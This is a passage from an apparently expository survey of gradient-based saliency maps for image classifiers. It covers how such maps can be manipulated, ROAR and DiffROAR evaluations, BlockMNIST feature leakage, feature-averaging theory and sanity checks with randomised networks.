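$P$ is difficult to find. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. On CIFAR10, a photograph's nearest neighbours show different scenes rather than slight variations of it, so they trained an autoencoder for each class and took the directions in which its output varies most. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the same step for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging. After projection onto the estimated tangent spaces, the maps of the original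 and altered networks looked much alike again. They then fine-tuned networks to change the projected maps directly, but these maps changed far less than the raw ones had.

The projected maps were also less noisy, though even a random vector in the tangent space looks structured. A projected map shows only on-manifold sensitivity, which is all that matters if all inputs will come from the same source as the training data. But the second two-pixel network does react strongly to its second pixel, and the projected map doesn't show this. A user would want to know about it if somebody might tamper with the inputs or the camera might be faulty.

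### A ripple too small to notice

A gradient can also change when two networks agree almost exactly at every possible input, on the manifold and off it. A function that rises and falls fast enough can be very steep while hardly moving. In the published version of their paper, Srinivas and Fleuret add a sine wave of small amplitude and high frequency to the loss. For example, adding

$$g(x) = 0.001 \sin(100000\, x_1)$$

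moves the loss by at most 0.001. The derivative of $g$ with respect to the first pixel is $100\cos(100000\,x_1)$, so the loss-gradient can change by as much as 100.

Taken literally, this fails on images that the network classifies with near certainty, because cross-entropy can't fall below zero. The first version of the paper avoids the problem by adding a different small function to the logit of each class. Adding the wave only to the logit of the true class $i$ still changes the loss by at most 0.001, and it changes the loss-gradient by about $1 - p_i$ times the gradient of the wave. At $p_i = 0.99$, this change is at most 1 instead of 100. But the same factor shrinks the network's original loss-gradient, so the wave dominates the map just as much as before.

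The repairs for the other manipulations don't remove a ripple. Centring fails because the ripple belongs to only one class, and projection fails if the ripple runs along the manifold. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image works, because the ripple repeats about 60 times between neighbouring brightness levels of an 8-bit image and its slopes cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove a steady off-manifold slope such as $5x_2$, which is the same at every noisy copy. An auditor who suspects any of these tricks would have to combine the repairs.

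In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) give some reason to think that real networks bend sharply enough to matter, even if not this sharply. They changed the image and left the network, a pretrained VGG-16, unaltered. A barely visible perturbation could make the saliency map of a dog look like that of a cat in another photograph, while the class probabilities stayed nearly the same. They did this with 100 random ImageNet images for each of six kinds of map, and no classification changed.

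Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that give the same output. A ReLU passes positive values on unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so in a network built from ReLUs this surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. A short step across a kink abruptly changes the gradient's direction but hardly changes the output. When they compute the map, they round off the kinks by replacing each ReLU with the smooth function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$. They prove that the direction of the gradient then changes by at most $\beta C$ times the distance travelled along the surface, where $C$ depends on the weights. Lowering $\beta$ restored the original maps.

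*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, restates the finding more strongly, saying that the map can change by an arbitrarily large amount. This can't be right for the plain gradient of a fixed network. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces and therefore finitely many gradients, so the largest difference between them is finite.

### What a purpose-built network can refute

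The pair of two-pixel networks refutes the claim that good generalisation is sufficient for image-like gradients, because the second network is exactly as accurate as the first but its gradient mostly marks a pixel that is always blank. The fine-tuned networks show that common architectures, trained with common optimisers, can come close to such counterexamples with a modest loss of accuracy.

The original claim concerned only accuracy on data like the training data. A defender might reasonably argue that the altered networks don't truly generalise, because they behave oddly on inputs just off the data manifold, but this argument gives up the original claim. Good behaviour off the manifold is a form of robustness, which one has to measure separately.

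Constructions of this kind also show that the opposite inference fails, because a network can have an image-like map without having learned anything. Adding $\frac{c}{2}\|x\|^2$ to all the logits of any network, even one with random weights, shifts them equally and so changes no prediction. It also adds $c\,x$, a scaled copy of the image, to each logit's gradient, so for large $c$ every logit-gradient looks like the input. This does not show that the maps of ordinary networks are meaningless, and for the same reason neither does the "42".

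All of these networks were deliberately made to have the gradients they show. Heo and colleagues had to add a second term to the loss, because nothing in cross-entropy alone would pull a map towards the edge of the image. In the two-pixel example, the data never change the weight on $x_2$, so ordinary training would end with a weight of 5 only if it started there. Of all the networks that fit the data equally well, ordinary training produces some and practically never produces others. It's quite possible that the ones it produces have image-like gradients partly because of what they learned in order to generalise, and the altered networks are not evidence for or against this.

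If networks with nearly the same accuracy can have gradients that look like the input image or like a picture of a number, then accuracy alone can't account for the difference. A full explanation of the resemblance has to name something else that ordinary training, the architecture or the images contribute.

Dombrowski and colleagues' result comes closer to ordinary conditions because they did not alter the network. They found points very close to real photographs where an accurate, ordinarily trained classifier had gradients resembling a different picture. But finding those points took a few thousand steps of gradient descent for each image, so the gradients at the unmodified photographs could still reflect what the network had learned.

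## Accurate networks whose gradients highlight uninformative pixels

An ordinarily trained network that is accurate but has misleading gradients would be better evidence than an altered one. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, looked for such networks. They first stated the assumption people make when reading a saliency map, that pixels with larger gradient magnitudes matter more to the network's prediction. They tested this assumption on standard image datasets and on artificial images whose informative pixels they knew, and then proved that it fails in a simplified case.

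### Removing pixels and retraining

Deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring how far accuracy falls is an unreliable test of the map, because the network was not trained on pictures with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, not from lost information.

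Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), takes this into account. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour, train a new network from scratch on the result, and repeat the training five times. The better the map, the further accuracy should fall. They checked the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

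On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, removing the pixels that the plain gradient ranked highest hurt accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every removal level from 10% to 90%. A simple edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all, did at least as well as the gradient. But when Hooker and colleagues squared the gradient values before ranking them, the gradient did slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of absolute values, so the bad result must be partly due to the signs or to how the colour channels were combined. Maps of absolute values are probably a little better than the first result suggests.

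Shah and colleagues turned ROAR into a comparison between the two ends of the ranking. Let $P(S)$ be the best test accuracy that a given architecture can reach when every image keeps only the pixels in the set $S$ and the rest are zero. They define

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = P(\text{top } k) - P(\text{bottom } k)$$

and estimate both terms by retraining. If a network trained on the top 10% of pixels reaches 60% accuracy and one trained on the bottom 10% reaches 70%, DiffROAR is −10 points. A random ranking gives zero on average. Keeping the bottom 10% is the same as removing the top 90%, so the second term is in effect a ROAR measurement.

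They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the predicted class's logit-gradient. The results for ordinary training depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | positive at every level below 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MLP | no better than random at most levels |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | negative below about 40% of pixels |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | negative below about 40% of pixels |

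For the two ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Loss-gradients gave the same result at pixel fractions below about 30%. Adding the same function to all the logits doesn't change the loss-gradients, so such a function can't explain the result there.

The negative values do not hold for every architecture. With 20% of pixels kept, DiffROAR was about −5 points for a DenseNet121, 2 for an InceptionV3 and 1 for a VGG11, which is close to what a random ranking would give. Adversarially trained versions of the three networks scored about 15. Robust networks had positive values on all four datasets, and the values rose with the size of the perturbations used in training. But these networks, like those of Tsipras and colleagues, were less accurate on ordinary test images.

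### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining creates a new problem because the network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* pointed out in 2019. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by training a network on CIFAR-10 using only the black-and-white masks, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy for one kind of map, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

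Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was, and the retrained network classifies the image by the hole's position. ROAR therefore rates the perfect map very poorly. DiffROAR also fails, because the position of the remaining pixels reveals the side whether a network is trained on the top-ranked pixels or the bottom-ranked ones. Both networks reach 100% accuracy, so the perfect map scores zero, the same as a random map.

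Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by filling each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to see. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first had produced unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods, but this change raised the rank correlation between them from −0.01 to 0.61. Even so, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a map still improved its rating in most comparisons on this debiased test, although blurring adds no information about the network.

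Shah and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test using random noise instead of zeros to fill the masked pixels, and the results stayed the same. But a patch of noise stands out from a photograph about as clearly as a patch of black does, so the retrained network could still detect the mask.

The arrangement of the pixels may matter in another way, because a random tenth of them, scattered over the photograph, is enough to classify it fairly well (63.53% accuracy in Hooker and colleagues' test). If the high-gradient pixels sit close together and the low-gradient ones are spread out, the low-gradient set roughly samples the whole picture and could give higher accuracy for that reason alone. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the negative values. Still, DiffROAR results on photographs are only suggestive, and Shah and colleagues themselves say that a conclusive test needs data whose informative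 pixels are known in advance.

### BlockMNIST

The BlockMNIST dataset is built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same kind of pattern, a square patch made of straight lines, and carries no information about the class. The block on top is chosen at random, with equal odds. The design imitates photographs, in which the object can be in different places and the background also contains edges.

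Ordinarily trained MLPs and ResNet18s reached 99.99% test accuracy, which no network could do without relying on the digit. Setting the null block to zero left the prediction unchanged for almost every image. Yet the input-gradients of these networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the brightness in the null block came from other images. In half of the training set the digit sits in that block, so the network has learned to detect digits there. They used the term feature leakage to mean that the gradient highlights places that are informative in other images as well as those informative in the present one.

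The control experiment fixed the digit in the top block of every image. With only this change, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. Far fewer of the highest-ranked pixels fell in the null block than before. The leakage also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits as classes, and it disappeared in each case when the digit was always in the top block.

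A ResNet can treat the two positions differently even though it applies the same convolutional filters everywhere, because the digits lie close to the image border and the network can use the border to locate them. Networks trained with the digit always on top were only about 55% accurate when the digit was at the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing.

BlockMNIST thus shows that, even with ordinary training, good generalisation is not sufficient for gradients to show the object. But the dataset is very simple, with two possible object positions and a single repeated background. Objects in photographs appear in many positions and sizes, so the amount of leakage there could be quite different.

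### The feature-leakage theorem

Shah and colleagues then proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version. Each input consists of $d$ blocks. One of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal $y u$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length one. Every block contains random noise of length at most $\eta$, so the last $d/2$ blocks contain only noise.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and infinite width. Chizat and Bach showed earlier that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. The margin is the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the data, where $f$ is the logit. A max-margin classifier has the largest margin possible for weights of a given total size. The theorem is that if $\eta < 1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss-gradient, for every input, has the same non-zero length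 in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the rest.

The theorem guarantees that one such classifier exists. It doesn't exclude other max-margin classifiers with different gradients, and it doesn't cover networks with many layers.

The smallest interesting case has ten inputs, no noise and blocks of a single number. Every input has nine zeros, and one of its first five coordinates is 1 or −1, which is also the label. Let $s = x_1 + \dots + x_5$ and $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$. Up to a constant factor, the max-margin classifier in the proof is

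$$f(x) = \phi(s + 1) - \phi(1 - s)$$

For $s$ between −1 and 1 this equals $2s$, so the network simply adds up the five coordinates. Take the input with a 1 in third place and zeros elsewhere. Its label is 1, $f$ is positive, and the gradient points in the direction

$$(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

Only the third coordinate contains anything, but the first five all get the same gradient. The last five, which are never informative, get none. (The input lies on a kink of $f$, where the slope changes from 2 to 1, but the gradient's direction is the same on both sides.)

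Nothing in the data forces this. The following network, also with one hidden layer, classifies every input correctly too:

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\phi(3x_i - 1) - \phi(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

At the same input, the neurons for the four empty coordinates are switched off, and the gradient is $(0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to this solution. Ordinary training doesn't, because $h$ has a smaller margin than $f$ for the same total weight size, as the proof measures it (about 0.03 compared with 0.20). A neuron that adds up all five coordinates contributes on every input of its class, while a neuron that responds to only one coordinate is inactive on four-fifths of them.

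Experiments on networks with 10,000 hidden neurons agreed with the theorem. The ordinary network classified every test input correctly. Like a linear model, it gave equal weight to all five coordinates, although it could have distinguished them.

### Why gradient descent averages features

Other theoretical work suggests that this preference isn't limited to block-shaped data. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied inputs grouped into $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each cluster has a label $y_j = \pm 1$. They considered a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the training loss becomes small enough, known results imply that the direction of the weights approaches that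 of a stationary point of the margin problem.

Frei and colleagues proved that, at every such point, the network classifies new inputs well if it has somewhat more than $k$ training examples, however many neurons it has. They also proved that if both labels have a fair share of the clusters, moving an input by about $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to change the network's label for nearly every input. The move is always along the same line, $\sum_j y_j \mu_j$, which combines all the clusters.

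A much more stable network exists, with one neuron per cluster, weights $4\mu_j/d$ and a bias of −2, so that only the neuron for the input's own cluster is active. Frei and colleagues compare it with the linear rule whose weights are $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j y_j \mu_j$. For example, with $d = 10{,}000$ and 25 exactly perpendicular clusters, the linear rule changes its answer at a distance of 20 from a cluster centre, while the network does so only at about 71.

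In the stable network, the gradient at a cluster centre points entirely along that centre. In the linear rule, it contains all 25 cluster directions equally, so only 1/25 of its squared length, or 4%, belongs to the input's own cluster, and the other 96% belongs to unrelated clusters. Frei and colleagues' theorem is about how easily labels change, so it doesn't give the exact gradient of a trained network, but it shows that trained networks are about as fragile as the linear rule, for the same reason.

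Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, after a finite number of training steps, each neuron's weights come close to a multiple of the average of all the cluster centres with that neuron's label. This confirmed, in a slightly different setting, a conjecture by Min and Vidal. The proof requires exactly perpendicular centres, very small initial weights, a fixed output layer and a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which is about ten billion for ten clusters, ignoring constants. The condition on dimensions seems much stricter than necessary, because they observed the same averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

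Li and colleagues also found the same pattern in features of real images. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained the last two layers of a pretrained ResNet18 to tell the groups apart. Each weight vector was about equally similar to the average features of each of the five classes in its group. When they trained on the original ten labels, each weight vector mainly matched its own class. They similarly proved that if the labels identify each input's cluster, gradient descent learns the clusters separately and the network becomes robust.

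More detailed labels would not necessarily remove the leakage in BlockMNIST, which persisted with ten digit classes. Those labels identify the digit but not its block, so the network can still predict them without distinguishing the two positions. The labels in most photograph collections also name an object, such as "dog", without giving its location.

### Sensitivity and relevance

A defender of gradient maps could say that the gradient in the null block is correct, because a derivative measures what would happen if a pixel changed. In the ten-input example, changing the first coordinate from 0 to −1 lowers $s$ from 1 to 0 and leaves the network undecided, just as changing the third coordinate from 1 to 0 would. The network is therefore as sensitive to the empty first coordinate as to the third, which contains the 1.

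The BlockMNIST experiments support this reply, because the gradient is bright where a digit would affect the prediction. A network trained with the digit in either block responds to a digit in either block, and its gradient is bright in both. A network trained with the digit always on top has 55% accuracy when the digit is at the bottom, which shows that it hardly responds to digits there, and its gradient there is dark.

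Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but they point out that people use these maps to find which parts of a given image the prediction depended on. Someone who sees a bright null block will wrongly conclude that the pattern of lines influenced the network. The defence treats the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, the effect of possible changes to a pixel. It gives up the claim that the gradient shows relevance, the contribution of what the pixel actually contains, which made it attractive as an explanation.

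One can try to estimate a pixel's relevance by multiplying its derivative by the pixel's value. This works in the ten-input example, since the four empty coordinates become zero and only the third remains. It works less well when the uninformative area isn't blank. The null block contains white lines, and Integrated Gradients, which includes a multiplication of this kind, still highlighted it. So did the other methods that Shah and colleagues tried on ordinary networks, including occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and measures the change in the output. Zeroing the whole null block and checking whether the prediction changes shows directly whether the block is relevant, but one has to know beforehand which area to test.

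Leakage explains why an accurate network's gradient can be large at uninformative pixels, but not why the gradient resembles the image. In the ten-input network, the gradient lies along the same line for every input, so it can't look more like one input than another. It reflects what the network learned from the whole training set, including what generalises, since it is zero for the coordinates that never matter. The gradients of ordinary image classifiers, however, contain a faint outline of the particular photograph. Features averaged over other photographs can't produce that outline, so it must come from something that changes with each image.

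## Image-like maps that come from architecture and display, not from learning

In a ReLU network, an image affects the logit-gradient only by determining which ReLUs are on and which values the pooling layers select. Both also happen in an untrained network, so the outline of a photograph could appear in a gradient without any learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from networks that can't generalise with maps from networks that can.

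### Random weights and random labels

One test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the learned weights of an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet with random ones, starting at the output and working back in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. The other shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST before training. The resulting networks fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on test images. The same convolutional network trained on the true labels was 99.2% accurate.

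They compared maps mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. To calibrate their measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave the same map however many layers of Inception were randomised. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from one computed with entirely random weights, so a doctor can't use it to learn how the network estimates age.

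For gradient times input (each derivative multiplied by its pixel's value) and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the sign of the values. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers were randomised, and the maps' absolute values remained rank-correlated with those of the original maps. But the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. In the networks that had memorised shuffled labels, both methods still clearly showed the digit, and guided backpropagation still marked most of it.

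### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains these results for guided backpropagation and an older variant, deconvolution. Both methods differ from the plain gradient only in how they treat ReLUs. The plain gradient passes through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the image. Deconvolution ignores that input and passes on only positive gradients. Guided backpropagation passes on a gradient only if both the gradient and the ReLU's input are positive.

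| ReLU's input | Gradient arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nie and colleagues start with a small network that has random weights and one layer of convolutional filters. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th patch of the image, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter and $v_{ij}$ the weight that connects the filter's response at that patch to the logit, then

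$$f(x) = \sum_j \sum_i v_{ij} \max(0, w_i^\top y_j)$$

The gradient that reaches patch $j$ is the sum of $v_{ij} w_i$ over the filters active at that patch. A filter is active if $w_i^\top y_j > 0$, meaning it points at least slightly in the direction of the patch. Random filters point in all directions, but the expected average of the active ones is a scaled copy of the patch, even without training, because their components perpendicular to $y_j$ cancel on average.

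The output weights determine whether this copy reaches the map. In a random network, they are negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel in the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation keeps only the copies with positive weights, so they add up.

Suppose a patch has two pixels with values $(0.6, 0.8)$, and 1,000 filters have entries drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each filter's output weight is 1 or −1 with equal odds. About 500 filters are on, and their average is about $(0.48, 0.64)$. Guided backpropagation adds up the roughly 250 of these with output weight 1, which gives about $(120, 160)$, with random errors of about 15 in each entry. This sum has nearly the same proportions as the patch. In the plain gradient, the filters with weight −1 cancel those with weight 1, leaving noise of about 22 in each entry.

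Guided backpropagation recovers every patch in this way, and the overlapping patches together form the image. (The average depends only on a patch's direction, so dark patches come back as strongly as bright ones.)

The recovery works well only if the patches are small, because the number of filters needed grows with the number of values in a patch. For colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters would keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected network treats the whole image as one patch. Even with the image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a random convolutional network with 64 filters.

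Deconvolution gives only noise in this small network because it includes the filters that are off, and the average of all the filters is zero. With max-pooling added, the gradient flows back mainly through filters that are on, because max-pooling selects the largest of several neighbouring responses, which is usually positive. Deconvolution then works much like guided backpropagation, though less exactly, which may explain the texture-like patterns in its maps. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat in fine detail, while the plain gradient gave noise.

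Training makes the guided backpropagation map seem to concentrate on the object. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. This apparent focus on the object can mislead. Nie and colleagues got nearly the same map whichever class's logit they started from, and it made little difference whether the final, fully connected layers had trained or random weights.

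The plain gradient, by contrast, differed greatly between classes. This alone doesn't show that it identifies what matters for each class, since two maps of unrelated noise also differ greatly. The gradient differed greatly between classes even in the random VGG-16, which can't recognise any of them.

### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input puts the image into the map directly. Take a row of eight pixels with a white stroke on a black background, $x = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)$, and two untrained networks with the gradients

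$$(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$$
$$(-0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$$

Neither gradient shows the stroke. Multiplied by the image, they become

$$(0, 0, 0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5, 0, 0)$$
$$(0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0, 0)$$

The correlation between these two maps is exactly zero. But their absolute values are identical, 0.5 at every pixel of the stroke and zero elsewhere, so a viewer would see the same stroke in both. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern: the signs were unrelated, but the outline persisted. They also multiplied real images by random vectors and found that the image dominated the product, especially when most of the image was black.

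Integrated Gradients ends with a similar multiplication, by the difference between the image and the baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the weight-randomisation test on an Inception network without this step. Leaving it out reduced the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation by almost half. On MNIST networks trained with random labels, the maps without the multiplication had almost no structure from the image. They recommend drawing every such map both with and without the multiplication, which takes little extra computation and shows how much of the map is simply the input.

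*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) likewise found that gradient times input still showed a handwritten 3 in a network fitted to randomised data, and proposed a modification that removes this misleading image. Passing the check doesn't establish that what remains explains the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a method can pass both randomisation tests and still be uninformative in use.

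### Absolute values, scaling and smoothing

Taking absolute values can't produce an outline where the gradient has the same magnitude everywhere. In the eight-pixel example, both plain gradients become a uniform 0.5. It can reveal an outline if the gradient is larger in magnitude near the object but changes sign from pixel to pixel. It can also change whether a method passes a test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which Integrated Gradients failed the weight test with absolute values and passed it with signed ones. Both results are correct, but people who look at a map of absolute values see the version that fails.

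The brightness scale also affects what a map appears to show. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map by its extreme values, which vary almost arbitrarily between methods, as Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Smilkov and colleagues capped the largest values, which keeps a map from coming out nearly black but also brightens faint structure, whatever its source. Edges that an untrained network would also show then become as visible as anything the network has learned.

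SmoothGrad averages the gradients from noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the grain and leaves whatever those gradients have in common. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, observes that in the weight test SmoothGrad's map turns into a noisy edge detector rather than into noise. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports results for a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 pictures from its apple classes. When only the classifier layer was randomised, the rank correlation between the original and new maps was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. When the whole network was randomised, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.18.

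A correlation of 0.26 is far above what unrelated noise would give, so some of the SmoothGrad map doesn't depend on learning. That part may not all be image structure, because two maps would also correlate if both were brighter in the middle than at the borders.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit. If an untrained network also responds to the digit, its map will look the same, and this similarity is not evidence against the method.

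Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from one group of classes determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its plain gradient and its guided backpropagation map both highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a random ResNet18 highlighted both pictures. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

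This evidence consists of example images without similarity figures, but it shows that the guided map can depend on what a network has learned. The theory of Nie and colleagues allows for that, because trained convolutional layers can filter out the patches that don't matter. We still can't infer from a good-looking map that a network has learned, because the objection itself relies on untrained networks producing plausible maps of single objects.

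Binder and colleagues raise a more serious problem for the plain gradient. Similarity measures such as structural similarity are close to zero for two maps of independent noise, so a noisy method easily passes the randomisation test, whether or not its useful part depends on the weights. Suppose the maps before and after randomisation share the same outline, with variance 1, and each contains independent noise with variance 9. Their correlation is only $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, even though the outline hasn't changed. If averaging over 50 noisy copies reduced the noise variance to $9/50 = 0.18$, the correlation would rise to $1/1.18$, or about 0.85.

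Hedström and colleagues tried this averaging on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using 50 noisy copies of each image. It made gradient maps from before and after randomisation much more similar, but hardly changed the similarity of guided maps. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore makes the plain gradient look better in the test, but explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

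Another weakness is that the test randomises the top layers first. While only those are random, the lower layers still contain trained filters, and any faithful map should reflect them. If those filters don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers won't either. Binder and colleagues also prove that strongly active channels probably still dominate under random weights. If one group of channels is five times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to a positive response. In a ResNet-34, randomising a single late layer left the logits highly correlated with the original ones, because the skip connections carry signals past that layer.

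Results from partly random networks are weak evidence about maps that arise without learning. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, saliency maps of a VGG16 kept similarities of 0.19 to 0.42 on three measures after its last three feed-forward layers were randomised. The convolutional layers still had their trained weights, so this similarity may come from learned filters.

Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the patches that each map ranked highest and measuring how fast the output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly did better than the plain gradient, although it does worse on the weight-randomisation test. This supports using it to find sensitive regions, but an edge detector would probably do well too, since blurring changes only patches that contain edges or texture. They advise using randomisation only to decide whether a map depends on the weights at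 all, and not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström and colleagues proposed a second revision that avoids comparing pairs of maps. It sorts a map's values into bins, calculates the entropy of the histogram, and measures how much this entropy rises when the whole network is randomised. No method was consistently best across their four combinations of network and dataset. This measure doesn't help determine whether a map resembles the image, because a histogram ignores where the pixels are, so shuffling them would destroy the picture without changing the entropy.

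### Edges in the plain gradient of an untrained network

A good-looking map is no evidence that the network has learned to classify if it comes from guided backpropagation, deconvolution in a network with max-pooling, gradient times input, or Integrated Gradients with absolute values. The plain gradient is harder to judge, because the tests compare maps with each other, not with the image. A map could change completely when the weights are randomised and still show the object's outline.

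Adebayo and colleagues show how such an outline can arise without learning. Their example is a network with a single convolutional filter and a ReLU, whose output is the sum of the responses at all positions. A one-dimensional version is easy to calculate. Let the pixels be $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4)$, and let the filter add −2 times the pixel on the left to the pixel on the right. In the dark area, the response is −0.1, and in the bright area it is −0.4, so the ReLU is off in both. Only at the two positions next to the edge is the response positive, at 0.2. The gradient is

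$$(0, 0, -2, -2, 1, 1, 0, 0)$$

which marks the edge and nothing else, with a filter that nobody trained.

This result differs from that of Nie and colleagues, who found that the plain gradient of a random convolutional network is noise, because the two networks have different output weights. Adding up the responses gives every position the same weight, so all positions in a flat area get the same gradient and the edges stand out. In the network of Nie and colleagues, each position has its own random weight, so even a flat area produces noise. ResNets and Inception networks average over positions before the last layer, which also weights every position equally, while VGG-16 has separate weights for each position. Untrained ResNets should therefore show more edges than an untrained VGG-16, though the random layers between input and output may hide much of the difference.

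The evidence suggests that the raw gradient of a fully random network usually looks like noise, with at most a weak trace of the image's edges that averaging can bring out. An outline in a plain gradient is therefore better evidence of learning than one in a guided map, but a faint outline, particularly after smoothing, could come from the architecture alone. Drawing the same map with random weights shows how much the architecture contributes, which varies between networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes such comparisons as a standard statistical test for interpretability findings. Applied to probing, which looks for information in a network's internal activations, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

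However, comparing a trained network with a randomly weighted one shows only the effect of training, not of generalisation specifically. A better control is a network that has memorised random labels, since it has also been trained. Adebayo and colleagues used this control only on small pictures of digits and clothing. The plain gradient changed substantially there, but that doesn't establish whether the gradient of a network that had memorised random labels for photographs would still show grainy outlines of the photographs.

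## The density explanation: class scores as a model of the images

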